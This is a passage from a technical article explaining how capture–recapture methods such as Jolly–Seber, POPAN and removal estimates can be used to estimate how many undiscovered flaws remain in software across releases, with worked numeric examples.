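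Reversals may be common where many people edit code quickly. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, studied volunteers tidying a very large AI-written proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In 81 of 204 pairs of successive fixes to the same file, the second fix took out at least one line that the first had introduced, or brought back one that the first had deleted. This count is an upper limit on true reversals, because some of the later edits only improved a line.

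### How matching errors change the estimate

Suppose two searches of one version find 100 flaws each, and 40 flaws appear in both. The estimated total is 100 × 100 / 40 = 250 flaws. A reviewer who misses ten of the matches counts 30 and gets an estimate of 333. A reviewer who recognises all 40 but also wrongly matches ten pairs of different flaws counts 50 and gets 200.

*Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) describes such errors by the precision of the matching (the share of declared matches that are real) and its recall (the share of real matches that the reviewer declares). The errors multiply the estimate by precision divided by recall, which is 1/0.75 = 1.33 for the reviewer who misses ten matches and 0.8/1 = 0.8 for the one who invents ten. A reviewer who makes both mistakes gets 250 only because the errors cancel, and has attached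 ten rediscoveries to the wrong flaws, which makes those flaws' capture histories wrong.

If a careful recheck of a sample shows that reviewers miss a quarter of the matches and declare no false ones, the team can divide its 30 declared matches by 0.75 to recover the 40 true matches. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020) gives a correction for two lists, with a variance formula. The formula also helps investigators decide how large the sample should be.

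An uncorrected estimate may be wrong without showing any sign of it. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used three incomplete logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all three. When exact identifiers linked the records, the 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time in both test environments. Matching records by the actions' effects sometimes paired different actions that had the same effect, and the figure fell to 89% in one environment and 40% in the other. Matching bug reports by their symptoms carries the same risk.

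### False finds and the Lean index

Takamatsu and colleagues also compared a capture–recapture estimate with a known total, counting uses of definitions and theorems rather than flaws. For 1,000 files, the compiled proof gave a full list of 74,660 uses of items from other files. A simple text search found 14,704 possible uses, of which 12,025 were real. Treating the compiled list and the text search as the two captures gives an estimate of 74,660 × 14,704 / 12,025, or about 91,300, which is 22% too high. The 95% interval, 90,654 to 91,930, was far above the true total because it allowed only for chance.

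Takamatsu and colleagues explain that the size of this error follows from algebra. The compiled list is used both as one of the two captures and as the true total, so the estimate exceeds the truth by a factor of exactly 14,704/12,025, however many real uses the text search misses. The comparison therefore can't show how well the method works with the two incomplete lists a flaw hunter has.

A false match pairs two different real flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. A false find, which is an entry for a flaw that does not exist, raises the estimate because it lengthens one list without adding to the overlap. If a fifth of the finds in each search are false and the searches share none of them, the estimate is 1/(0.8 × 0.8) = 1.56 times what it should be. Teams should therefore confirm finds before counting them. Kim and colleagues rejected 58 of 334 reports, mostly because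 the demonstration would not build or never caused a crash.

### Lessons from lost tags

Ecologists have studied missed matches mainly through tag loss. An animal that has lost its tag looks new when trappers catch it again, and its old record ends as if it had died. The same happens when reviewers fail to recognise a known flaw. If 90% of flaws survive a release and reviewers can still recognise 90% of the survivors, an ordinary Jolly–Seber analysis will estimate survival at about 81%.

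Wildlife studies usually account for lost tags by giving some animals two and checking how often one is missing. A team could likewise keep two identifiers for each flaw, such as a saved input and a written account of the root cause. Suppose 81 rediscoveries match on both, 9 only on the input and 9 only on the account. Each identifier then fails about one time in ten, and an estimated 9 × 9 / 81 = 1 rediscovery matches on neither. This assumes that the two fail independently, which is doubtful if one code rewrite can make both obsolete.

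Even with double tagging, an animal that loses both tags enters the data as a new one. Malcolm‐White, McMahon and Cowen (2020), in *Complete tag loss in capture–recapture studies affects abundance estimates*, simulated how this affects a Jolly–Seber model that allows for tag loss. In the worst case, with 90% survival, 90% capture and 20% tag retention over ten sampling occasions, the estimated superpopulation was nearly three times the true one. The survival and capture estimates hardly changed, so plausible values for these don't show that the total is right. For a real population of elephant seals, ignoring the problem raised the abundance estimates by 8% to 53%. The bias grew with the length of the study, so estimates for products with many releases may be especially prone to it.

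Tag loss also adds unknowns. If births, survival and capture probability all vary from round to round, the Jolly–Seber model cannot separate some of them at the ends of a study. A known flaw missing from the last round may have been removed or overlooked, and without a later round to check, we can estimate only the product of survival and capture probability. Cai, Yurchak and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter redundancy in Jolly‐Seber tag loss models*, proved that adding independent tag loss creates no further problem of this kind in the model itself.

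Sparse data can make quantities inseparable. In a simulated three-occasion study with a 10% chance of capture and 20% rates of survival and tag retention, some additional quantities remained inseparable until each group had a million tagged animals. Cai and colleagues found a milder case in a three-year study of walleye, a freshwater fish, partly because nobody caught and tagged new fish in the final year. A software team would make the same mistake if it only checked known flaws in its last round. It still needs to retest them, because retesting measures their survival directly and so helps to separate survival from capture.

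### A record for three flaws

The invented record below follows three flaws through four releases. Flaws in different releases count as the same if they have the same root cause, and each retest consists of several runs.

| | Round 1, version 1.0 | Round 2, version 1.1 | Round 3, version 1.2 | Round 4, version 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search effort | Teams X and Y, 100 hours each | Teams X and Y, 100 hours each | Teams X and Y, 100 hours each | Team X, 100 hours |
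| Flaw A: the image loader writes past the end of a buffer | X and Y both found it | Partial fix on 3 March. Nobody found it. Retest: present | Developers renamed the function. Y found it. Retest: present | Full fix on 9 September. Nobody found it. Retest: absent |
| Flaw B: expired passwords still work | X found it | Fix on 10 March. Nobody found it. Retest: absent | A merge undid the fix on 2 June. Nobody found it. Retest: present | X found it. Retest: present |
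| Flaw C: the export menu reveals private file names | Later retest: absent | Later retest: absent | Nobody found it. Later retest: present | X found it and filed two reports |

The capture histories are 1010 for A, 1001 for B and 0001 for C. B has a 0 for both rounds 2 and 3, but the retests show that it was absent in round 2 and overlooked in round 3. After finding C, the team ran the test for C on the older versions and found that the flaw first appeared in version 1.2. A retest never counts as a find, because the person running it already knows where to look.

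## Computing the Jolly–Seber estimate

The Lincoln–Petersen formula goes wrong under turnover because it counts every flaw found in the first round as still present in the second. The Jolly–Seber method first estimates how many known flaws remain, then scales that number up to estimate the total number of flaws present. It needs at least three rounds because it uses the findings of later rounds to estimate what an earlier round missed.

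### Five counts from each round

For each round, a team needs five numbers:

- n, the number of different flaws that searchers found
- m, the number of those n flaws that they already knew from earlier rounds
- R, the number of the n flaws that developers left in place afterwards
- r, the number of those R flaws that searchers found again in any later round
- z, the number of flaws that searchers knew before this round, missed in it and found again later

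Suppose a company releases four versions, and searchers spend one round on each. Every version has 1,000 flaws. Between versions, rewriting removes a fifth of the flaws and adds 200 new ones. Each round finds half the flaws present, and for now nobody patches a flaw because searchers found it. On average, the record will look like this:

| | Found in round 2 | Found in round 3 | Found in round 4 |
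|---|---|---|---|
| Last found in round 1 | 200 | 80 | 32 |
| Last found in round 2 | | 200 | 80 |
| Last found in round 3 | | | 200 |
| Never found before | 300 | 220 | 188 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Ecologists use the same layout. According to the textbook *Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations* (2016), Leslie showed in 1952 that the most informative fact about a recaptured animal is the time of its last capture, rather than its first.

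All the counts come from this table. For round 2, m is the 200 known flaws in that round's column. The total of the row for flaws last found in round 2 is r, so r is 200 + 80 = 280, and z is the number of flaws that searchers found in round 1, missed in round 2 and found later, 80 + 32 = 112. For round 3, m is 80 + 200 = 280, r is 200, and z is 32 + 80 = 112. Both n and R are 500 in each round.

### From known flaws to all flaws

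Let M be the number of known flaws present when a round begins. Searchers found 500 flaws in round 1, but they can't tell from the finds alone how many survived into version 2. At least 200 did, because searchers found them again. The other 300 were either gone or missed.

We can separate the two by comparing two groups of flaws just after round 2. The first is the 500 flaws that searchers have just found. The second is the M − m known flaws that were present but missed. All are in version 2, so if the model's assumptions hold, they have the same chance of turning up later. Searchers later find 280 of the 500, or 56%. They also find 112 flaws from the missed group, which should be 56% of that group. The missed group therefore has 112/0.56 = 200 flaws. Adding the m = 200 known flaws that were found in round 2 gives M = 400.

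In symbols, the two shares are equal:

r / R = z / (M − m)

so

M = m + R · z / r

The 56% combines the chances of survival and capture. A flaw has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance of surviving to round 3 and being found there, and a 0.16 chance of being missed in round 3 and found in round 4. The team doesn't need to know the separate chances, because it estimates the combined chance from the r flaws.

The next step resembles Lincoln–Petersen. In round 2, 200 of the 500 finds were known flaws, or 40%. If known and unknown flaws are equally easy to find, known flaws make up about 40% of the stock. There are 400 of them, so the stock is 1,000:

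N = M · n / m

For round 3, M is 280 + 500 × 112 / 200 = 560, and N is 560 × 500 / 280 = 1,000. Both estimates are correct. The Lincoln–Petersen formula applied to the first two rounds gives 500 × 500 / 200 = 1,250, because it uses 500 as the number of known flaws in version 2 when only 400 are left. The capture probability, m/M, is 0.5 in rounds 2 and 3.

*Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations* illustrates the calculation with data from a study of field voles in the Yukon. In the sixth of eleven samples, trappers caught 101 voles, 79 of them already marked. They released 99 and later recaught 81 of these. They missed another 7 marked voles in the sixth sample but caught them later. These counts give an estimate of about 88 marked voles in a population of about 112. Two samples later, the estimated population fell from about 91 voles to 21 in the next sample, and estimated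 survival over that interval was 10%.

### Survival and births

Just after round 2, version 2 contains 200 known flaws that searchers missed and 500 that they have just found. Of these 700 flaws, an estimated 560 are still present in version 3, so survival is 560/700 = 0.8. The general formula for survival from round 2 to round 3 is

φ2 = M3 / (M2 − m2 + R2)

Survival from round 1 to round 2 is simpler to compute, because no flaws were known before round 1. It is M2/R1 = 400/500 = 0.8.

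Births are whatever survival does not explain. If 80% of the 1,000 flaws in version 2 survive, they account for 800 of the 1,000 in version 3. The remaining 200 must be new:

B2 = N3 − φ2 · (N2 − n2 + R2)

The term in brackets is the number of flaws that remain after developers patch any found in round 2. It equals N2 here because they patched none.

This step applies the survival rate of known flaws to all flaws, and its result includes the errors in both stock estimates. Births are therefore usually the least precise result. *Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations* says that for populations of 200 or fewer, capture probabilities must typically exceed 0.80 for a precise birth rate. It cites planning charts by Pollock, Nichols and colleagues (1990) in *Statistical inference for capture-recapture experiments*.

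The scope of the search also has to stay the same. Montana State University's *Estimating abundance & recruitment with mark-recapture methods* warns that population size and recruitment become meaningless if the study area changes. If searchers add an old, previously ignored component in round 3, its flaws will look like births. A component that developers wrote between the two versions doesn't cause this problem, because its flaws really are new.

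### Losses on capture

Now suppose developers patch 350 of the 500 flaws found in round 2, choosing them without regard to how easy they are to find. This leaves 150 in place, which is R. Searchers should later find 56% of these, so r is 84. The patches do not affect the known flaws that round 2 missed, so z is still 112. The estimate of M is 200 + 150 × 112 / 84 = 400, as before, and the estimated stock before patching is still 1,000.

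Counting patched flaws as if searchers could still find them inflates the Jolly–Seber estimate, as it does the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. If the team used R = 500 instead of 150, with r = 84, the formula would give 867 known flaws and a stock of 2,167.

Patching costs some precision, because fewer flaws are left to measure the chance of later rediscovery. *Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations* recommends confidence intervals devised by Bryan Manly, because the standard large-sample ones are too narrow. Some statisticians consider Manly's method slightly arbitrary, but the book judges that it works reasonably well. If every count equals its average, the intervals for version 2 are:

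| Patched after round 2 | R | r | Estimated stock | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 280 | 1,000 | 920 to 1,141 |
| 350 | 150 | 84 | 1,000 | 909 to 1,164 |
| 475 | 25 | 14 | 1,000 | 862 to 1,279 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | None |

A team can thus patch 70% of the flaws found in one round without making that round's estimate much worse. Leaving just 25 flaws in place still gives a usable estimate here, but only because searchers also left the round 1 flaws unpatched. Patching all 500 makes R and r both zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

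Some versions of the formula hide this failure. To reduce bias in small samples, the textbook adds 1 to several counts:

M = m + (R + 1) · z / (r + 1)

N = M · (n + 1) / (m + 1)

When R and r are both zero, the first line gives 200 + 112 = 312 known flaws, and the second gives a stock of 778. The 95% interval is 739 to 843, which excludes the true value of 1,000. Because no flaws were left in place, there is no data on how many missed flaws are never found, and the calculation in effect counts every known flaw that searchers miss as one they eventually find. A reader should therefore check that r is not zero or close to it before trusting an estimate.

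The survival and birth formulas need the same correction. After developers patch 350 flaws, version 2 has 650 left. Of these, 520 survive into version 3, where 200 new ones bring the total to 720. There are 200 + 150 = 350 known flaws after round 2 and 280 in version 3, so the survival rate is still 280/350 = 0.8. Births are 720 − 0.8 × 650 = 200. The survival rate covers only the flaws that developers left in place, and the 350 patches are counted separately as losses on capture.

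### The first and last rounds

The method gives no estimate of the stock for round 1 or round 4. No flaws are known before round 1, so M and m are both zero. No round follows round 4, so r and z are both zero.

| Quantity | Can be estimated | Cannot be estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Stock and capture probability | Rounds 2 and 3 | Rounds 1 and 4 |
| Survival | From round 1 to 2, and from 2 to 3 | From round 3 to 4 |
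| Births | From round 2 to 3 | From round 1 to 2, and from 3 to 4 |

Extra rounds add estimates for the middle of the study but leave the same gaps at each end. In an example from Montana State University, six samples yielded four estimates of population size and three of recruitment.

The last round matters most to a software team, because it usually covers the current version. Of the 500 flaws found in round 3, searchers find 200 again in round 4. With no later round to check, this gives only the product of survival and capture probability, which is 0.4. The following four accounts of version 4 all fit the record equally well:

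| Survival from round 3 to 4 | Capture probability in round 4 | Stock in version 4 | Births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 1,250 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 625 | 125 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 500 | 100 |

So even before allowing for chance, the data only narrow the current stock of flaws to between 500 and 1,250. The upper limit equals the Lincoln–Petersen estimate from rounds 3 and 4, which assumes that every known flaw has survived.

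*Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations* advises ecologists to start sampling before the period of interest and continue for at least two samples after it. Ecologists can wait for the later samples, but a software team that follows this advice will have an estimate for version 4 once it has searched version 5, when most users may have moved on. The delay is harmless for someone studying how a company's code has changed over the years, but it makes the estimate of little help in deciding whether to release version 4.

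The team could also assume that the capture probability did not change. If it was 0.5 in rounds 2 and 3, the estimated stock in round 4 is 500/0.5 = 1,000. This assumption is reasonable when the same people search for the same number of hours with the same tools. But if a better tool had raised the capture probability to 0.8, the true stock would be 625, and the team could not detect the mistake from the four rounds of finds. Recording search effort helps because a model can then let the capture probability depend on hours worked, but it can't account for an unrecorded improvement in skill.

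### Retesting every known flaw

A software team that retests every known flaw on the current version can count M instead of estimating it. Cooch and White (2009) describe "mark–resight" models for wildlife studies in which researchers know exactly how many marked animals are present. Researchers usually need radio transmitters or something similar to know this.

By the end of round 3, searchers in the example have found 500 + 300 + 220 = 1,020 different flaws. Retests on version 4 show that 624 are still there. The round 4 search finds 500 flaws, including 312 of these 624. The stock is therefore

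N4 = 624 × 500 / 312 = 1,000

No later round is necessary. Subtracting the 624 known flaws and the 188 new finds from the estimated total of 1,000 leaves 188 flaws that nobody has found. Retesting also provides the missing survival and birth estimates for the end of the study. Of the 280 + 500 = 780 flaws known just after round 3, 624 remain, so survival is 624/780 = 0.8, and births are 1,000 − 0.8 × 1,000 = 200.

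The result is also more precise. If the retests are accurate, Manly's method gives an interval of about 962 to 1,061 for version 4. Part of the gain comes from having more known flaws by then. For version 2, replacing the estimated M with a retested one would narrow the interval from 920–1,141 to 941–1,099.

However, searchers must not use the list of known flaws. Suppose those in round 4 consult it and confirm 100 known flaws that they would otherwise have missed. Their finds rise to 600, of which 412 are known, and the estimate falls to 624 × 600 / 412 = 909. If they instead skip 100 known flaws to avoid reporting duplicates, they have 400 finds, of which 212 are known, and the estimate rises to 1,177. It is safest to have different people search and retest, and to have the searchers report everything they find.

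Errors in the retests have a limited effect on the estimate. Searchers found 312 of the known flaws in round 4, so those are certainly present, and only the other 312 depend on the retests. If the retests wrongly show 10% of this second group as absent, M falls from 624 to about 593 and the estimated stock falls to 950.

Using the formula to get from 624 known flaws to 1,000 in total requires assuming that unknown flaws are as easy to find as known ones. Knowing M exactly does not show that this is true.

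#### Fixes that arrive late

Retesting also helps with fixes that developers make long after a flaw is found. If searchers find a flaw in round 1 but miss it in round 2, and developers patch it just before version 3, the flaw does not count as a loss on capture in round 2. An ordinary Jolly–Seber calculation therefore treats the patch as a natural disappearance. But developers can only target flaws they know about, so these patches break the assumption that known and unknown flaws are equally likely to survive.

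Suppose developers deliberately patch 300 of the 780 known flaws present after round 3, and 384 of the other 480 survive into version 4. Version 4 contains 700 × 0.8 + 200 = 760 flaws, and a search finds 380 of them, including 192 known ones. If M is taken from retests, the estimated number of flaws is 384 × 380 / 192 = 760, which matches the true count despite the patches.

Deliberate patches do affect the estimate of births. Dividing the 384 survivors by all 780 known flaws gives a survival of about 0.49 and 760 − 492 = 268 births. Excluding the deliberately patched flaws leaves 480 known flaws and 700 in total, so the correct survival is 384/480 = 0.8 and births are 760 − 0.8 × 700 = 200. A team should therefore remove deliberately patched flaws from both the known group and the total before estimating survival and births.

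#### Testing old versions

If the company has kept version 1, the team can also estimate the stock at the start of the study by testing later finds on that version. Of the 500 flaws found in round 1, searchers find 312 again later. Tests show that another 312 flaws, first found in rounds 2 to 4, were already in version 1. Since 312 later finds represent the 500 flaws found in round 1, the 312 that round 1 missed should also represent a group of 500. The stock in version 1 was therefore 500 + 500 × 312 / 312 = 1,000.

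This is the earlier formula for M, but with all the flaws in version 1 instead of the known ones. It works for every version except the newest, which has no later round.

### What later versions of the model estimate

Statisticians have since rewritten the model in several ways. In most modern versions, they calculate the probability of each capture history and choose the survival rates and capture probabilities that make the whole record most likely, instead of using the five counts directly.

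A flaw with the history 1010 was found in rounds 1 and 3 but not in rounds 2 and 4. After round 1, it must survive to round 2 (0.8), be missed there (0.5), survive to round 3 (0.8) and be found there (0.5). The chance that nobody finds it in round 4 is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.096, so about 48 of the 500 flaws found in round 1 should have this history. If developers patch a flaw right after it is found in round 3, we leave out the final 0.6, because searchers could not have missed it in round 4.

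The Cormack–Jolly–Seber model uses only this part of the calculation. It follows each flaw from its first find onward. It estimates survival and capture probabilities, but not how many flaws are present or how many are introduced, as Program MARK's *Model Structure* points out. It suits someone who wants to know how long flaws last when nobody deliberately fixes them. A patched flaw leaves the data after its last find.

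Carl Schwarz and Neil Arnason's version, often called POPAN after their software, also models first finds. It starts from the superpopulation and estimates what share of it entered at each round. In the four-round example without patches, the superpopulation is 1,000 + 200 + 200 + 200 = 1,600, and the shares are 62.5% for version 1 and 12.5% for each later version. The model calculates the next stock by subtracting losses on capture, applying survival and then adding births, according to Program MARK's *POPAN Model*. With 350 patches after round 2, the stock at round 3 is (1,000 − 350) × 0.8 + 200 = 720.

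POPAN still has the difficulty at the ends. Nichols and Hines list two ways to get an answer when survival, capture and entry all vary over time. The analyst can assume that the first two capture probabilities are equal and that the last two are equal, or that the first and last are both 1. In the example, the first assumption gives the correct superpopulation of 1,600. The second assumes that searchers found every flaw in versions 1 and 4, so the estimated stocks for those versions fall to 500 each and the estimated superpopulation to 1,400. Both assumptions fit the average record perfectly, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge of the searches.

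Roger Pradel's 1996 model estimates survival by reading capture histories forwards, and reads them backwards to estimate the share of current flaws that were already present in the previous round, which ecologists call seniority. Dividing survival by seniority gives the growth rate of the stock. In the example, 800 of the 1,000 flaws in version 3 were already in version 2, so seniority is 0.8. Survival is also 0.8, so the growth rate is 0.8/0.8 = 1. A team can use the growth rate to tell whether its stock is growing or shrinking, but not how large it is.

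When developers patch the flaws they find, the growth rate can be measured from the stock before or after patching. In *Investigations of potential bias in the estimation of lambda*, Hines and Nichols (2002) stress that the choice should fit the question. With 350 patches after round 2, the stock goes from 1,000 to 720, a growth rate of 0.72. Measured from the 650 flaws left after patching, the rate is 720/650, or about 1.11. Nichols and Hines interpret this second rate as the growth that would presumably have occurred without the trapping.

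That interpretation suits animals, which breed, better than flaws. If developers would have added 200 flaws with or without patching, the growth rate without patching would have been 1.00, not 1.11. The same objection applies to any model that expresses births as a rate per existing flaw. Developers introduce most new flaws by changing code, so the number of births, or births per thousand changed lines, is usually more useful.

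William Link and Richard Barker's version, from *Modeling association among demographic parameters in analysis of open population capture-recapture data* (2005), does use a rate per animal, which would be 0.2 in the example without patches. Its main attraction is that it expresses the model entirely in terms of quantities that the data can identify and separates losses on capture from the rest of the calculation. Program MARK's *Recruitment Parameters in Jolly-Seber Models* (2017) recommends it over MARK's Pradel models when a study has many such losses. Pradel's original method allowed for them, but MARK's implementation omits the necessary terms.

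| Formulation | What it estimates | Losses on capture |
|---|---|---|
| Cormack–Jolly–Seber | Survival and capture probability | Follows each removed flaw only up to its last find |
| Schwarz–Arnason (POPAN) | Also the superpopulation, the stock in each round and births | Subtracts them before calculating the next stock |
| Pradel | Survival, capture probability, and growth, seniority or births per flaw | Original method allows for them, but MARK's version does not |
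| Link–Barker | Survival, capture probability and births per flaw | Separates them from the other estimates |

POPAN is the most direct way to work out how many flaws are left, because it estimates the stock and allows for patches. Its superpopulation figure would overstate that number. In the four-round example, searchers never find 392 of the 1,600 flaws, but only 188 of those are in version 4.

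Program MARK's *Link-Barker Jolly-Seber Model* warns that a study with many losses on capture is probably of questionable value because removing animals may change how the population behaves. The warning is only partly relevant to flaws, which do not compete for food or mates, but it still applies where a patch introduces a new flaw or opens access to code that a crash used to block. No formulation of the Jolly-Seber model can replace the information lost when developers patch every flaw found.

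### Software and a test record

MARK remains the standard program, according to *openCR 2.2*, the manual for a newer package in the R programming language. Both programs fit all four formulations, though openCR gives some of them different names. openCR's JS.direct function also calculates the classic Jolly–Seber estimates from the counts. *marked Package Vignette* describes another R package, which fits Cormack–Jolly–Seber and POPAN-style models. For Python users, *Estimating survival and abundance in PyMC* (Patton, 2025) works through a POPAN model using data on European dippers, a species of bird. These programs do not automatically use retests, so a team that has retested its known flaws can calculate N = M · n / m by hand.

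Some programs offer both a full model and a conditional one, which analyses only the flaws that searchers found and then works out the total. According to the openCR manual, the choice has virtually no effect on the estimates. But Fewster says that although the two methods converge in large samples, the conditional one can do much worse when data are sparse. Since flaw records often contain few rediscoveries, the full model is the safer default.

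Fewster also advises keeping models simple and checking for survival or capture estimates that are exactly 0 or 1 or have unusually large errors. Such estimates often mean that the data can't separate two quantities. A common simplification is to hold survival constant across rounds. Holding births constant is riskier for software, because a major release may add far more code than a minor one.

A team can check its setup by entering a record with a known answer. These are the average numbers of flaws with each history in the four-round example:

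| History | Flaws | History | Flaws | History | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 32 | 1010 | 48 | 0101 | 48 |
| 1110 | 48 | 1001 | 32 | 0100 | 132 |
| 1101 | 32 | 1000 | 188 | 0011 | 88 |
| 1100 | 88 | 0111 | 48 | 0010 | 132 |
| 1011 | 32 | 0110 | 72 | 0001 | 188 |

The program should return a stock of about 1,000 for rounds 2 and 3, survival of 0.8 over the first two intervals, and 200 births between rounds 2 and 3. If it also prints a stock for round 1 or round 4, the analyst should find out which assumption produced it.

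## What discovery counts show when every found flaw is patched

When developers patch every flaw found in one round before the next begins, no flaw can be found twice. The Jolly–Seber counts m, R, r and z are all zero, and the only data left are the numbers of new finds in each round, u1, u2, u3 and so on. Ecologists have the same kind of data when they remove the animals they catch instead of tagging them, and they estimate the population from how quickly the catch falls. Software engineers have used models built on the same idea since the 1970s to predict how many bugs are left.

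### The removal estimate

*Removal modelling in ecology*, a systematic review, gives the basic principle: a constant effort removes a constant proportion of the animals present. If N flaws are present at first and each search finds a share p of those that remain, the average finds are

u1 = p · N

u2 = p · (1 − p) · N

Dividing the second line by the first gives u2/u1 = 1 − p, so p is (u1 − u2)/u1. Since N is u1/p,

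N = u1² / (u1 − u2)

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and p, the share of remaining flaws that each search finds, is 0.1. The first search finds 100 flaws, and developers patch them all. The second finds 90 of the other 900. The estimate of the original total is 100²/(100 − 90) = 1,000, which is correct, and 810 flaws are still hidden.

With more rounds, investigators can plot the finds in each round against the total number of flaws already removed. Here the points are 100 finds after 0 removals, 90 after 100 and 81 after 190. The line falls by one find for every ten flaws removed, so it reaches zero finds at 1,000 removals.

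The estimate depends on the difference between two counts, and that difference can be small compared with chance variation. In the example, the average difference is 10, with a standard deviation of about 14. In roughly a quarter of such studies, the second search would find at least as many flaws as the first, and the formula would give no usable answer. The estimate is much more precise when the searches are thorough. If p were 0.5, they would find 500 and 250 flaws on average, and the standard error of the estimate would be about 55.

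Even then, patching makes the estimate less precise. If the team had left the first 500 flaws in place, the second search would have found 500, 250 of them already known, and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would have had a standard error of about 32. *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg*, a letter about a medical-statistics paper, likewise concludes that Lincoln–Petersen is generally more efficient than the removal estimate, and warns that the latter is biased when capture probabilities vary.

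That bias can be large. If the second search in the first example were slightly less thorough, with p at 0.08, it would find 72 flaws and the estimate would fall to 357. At 0.12 it would find 108, more than the first search, and there would be no estimate. The estimate can also be too low when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose each search finds 100 easy flaws half the time and 100 hard ones a tenth of the time. The two searches then find 60 and 34 flaws, and the estimate is 138 instead of 200. The first search removes half of the easy flaws but only a tenth of the hard ones, so finds fall faster than they would if all flaws were equally easy to find.

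### Adding new flaws

Now suppose developers patch the first 100 flaws and introduce some new ones before the second search.

| New flaws between rounds | Stock before round 2 | Found in round 2 | Removal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 950 | 95 | 2,000 |
| 90 | 990 | 99 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | Undefined |
| 150 | 1,050 | 105 | −2,000 |

Fifty births are only 5% of the stock, but they double the estimate. In general, the formula returns

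N / (1 − B/u1)

so the error depends on how births compare with finds, not with the stock. If developers introduce half as many flaws as they fix, the estimate is twice the true figure, whether the program has 1,000 flaws or 100,000.

The hidden bugs that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas discuss also look like newly introduced bugs in a record of removals, because searchers can reach them only after developers fix the bug that blocks them.

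Ecologists have built removal models that allow for births, immigration, deaths and emigration. Matechou, McCrea and colleagues (2016) apply such models to common lizards and great crested newts in *Open models for removal data*. One version estimates the probability that trappers have removed the whole population. These models still need some pattern in the catches that separates arrivals from animals missed earlier, and software discovery counts may not have that pattern.

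### When finds level off

Suppose B new flaws appear before every round, undiscovered flaws persist until someone finds them, and p stays the same. If S flaws are present before one search, (1 − p) · S are left after it, and the next search starts with (1 − p) · S + B. The stock stops changing when these are equal:

S = (1 − p) · S + B

so

p · S = B

and

S = B / p

The left side of the second line is the number of flaws found per round, so in the long run searchers find B flaws per round, however good their search is. The stock of flaws before each search settles at B/p.

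A steady ten finds per round therefore fits very different products:

| Capture probability | New flaws per round | Found per round | Stock before each search | Left after each search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 990 |

Further rounds won't distinguish the three products, because each still yields ten finds per round on average. The team needs a separate estimate of p, for instance from flaws deliberately left in a frozen copy.

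A level series of discovery counts may not even be enough to estimate the number of births. With a stock of 1,000, no births and p at 0.01, searchers find about 10 flaws in the first round and about 9 in the eleventh. Chance moves each count by about 3, so nobody would notice a decline of 1. The stock also approaches its long-run level slowly when p is low. The gap between the two takes 69 rounds to halve at p = 0.01, compared with one round at p = 0.5.

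An accurate forecast of how many flaws will be found doesn't show how many remain. Leverett and colleagues predicted the number of vulnerabilities that a US government database would publish over a year to within 3% on average. Such forecasts help a company plan how many people it needs to install patches. But publication counts can be predictable whether the number of undiscovered flaws is small or enormous, and they also depend on how the database works. The researchers noted clear steps in the annual totals around 2005 and 2017, which they treated as changes in publication patterns.

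### Silent removals and better tools

Developers also delete flaws that nobody has found, for example when they rewrite a component. If they introduce no new ones, these deletions make the removal estimate too low, because the extra decline in discoveries has the same effect on the formula as a more thorough search. For example, if a rewrite removes a tenth of the 900 flaws left after the first search, the second search finds 81 and the estimate is 100²/19, or about 526. If developers also introduce 90 flaws, the second search finds 90 and the estimate returns to 1,000, but only because the two errors cancel.

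Silent removal changes the long-run result as well. If a share φ of the undiscovered flaws survives from one round to the next, the stock settles at

S = B / (1 − φ · (1 − p))

The stock is still the number of finds divided by p, but finds no longer equal births, because rewriting also removes flaws. For example, searchers might find ten flaws per round while 90% of the flaws they miss survive rewriting. If p is 0.5, the stock is 20 and developers introduce 11 flaws per round to replace the ten found and the one removed by rewriting. If p is 0.01, the stock is 1,000 and they introduce 109, because rewriting removes 99. So once the counts have settled, finds per round give only a minimum for births.

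When a team changes how it searches, the number of flaws it finds can rise while the number remaining falls, or the reverse. In the next example, a team starts with 1,000 flaws, adds ten before each later round, and improves its tools every time. Any flaws it doesn't find remain in the next round.

| Round | Capture probability | Stock before search | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |
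| 2 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 990 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 970 | 39 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 942 | 47 |

The stock has fallen by 6% even though finds have nearly quintupled, so a manager who looked only at the bug tracker might wrongly think the product was getting worse. If p stays at 0.05, finds will eventually return to ten per round and the stock will fall to 200. If searchers had instead lost interest after round 1, and p had dropped from 0.01 to 0.005, finds would have halved to five per round while the stock grew.

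### Reliability growth models

Software engineers usually record the time of each failure instead of dividing the search into rounds. A software reliability growth model fits a curve to those times and extends it to predict later failures. In the version that Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972, a program starts with N flaws, each of which has the same chance h of causing a failure per unit of time. Developers fix each flaw instantly and perfectly. While searchers are waiting for failure number i, the failure rate is

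h · (N − (i − 1))

so each fix lowers it by the same amount.

Goel and Okumoto's 1979 model makes the expected rate of finds proportional to the expected number of flaws left. The expected number found by time t is

F(t) = N · (1 − e^(−ht))

where N is now an average and not a fixed number. If h is about 0.105 per round, each round finds 10% of what remains, so the expected finds from 1,000 flaws are again 100, 90 and 81. With only two equal rounds of data, the fitted N is exactly u1²/(u1 − u2).

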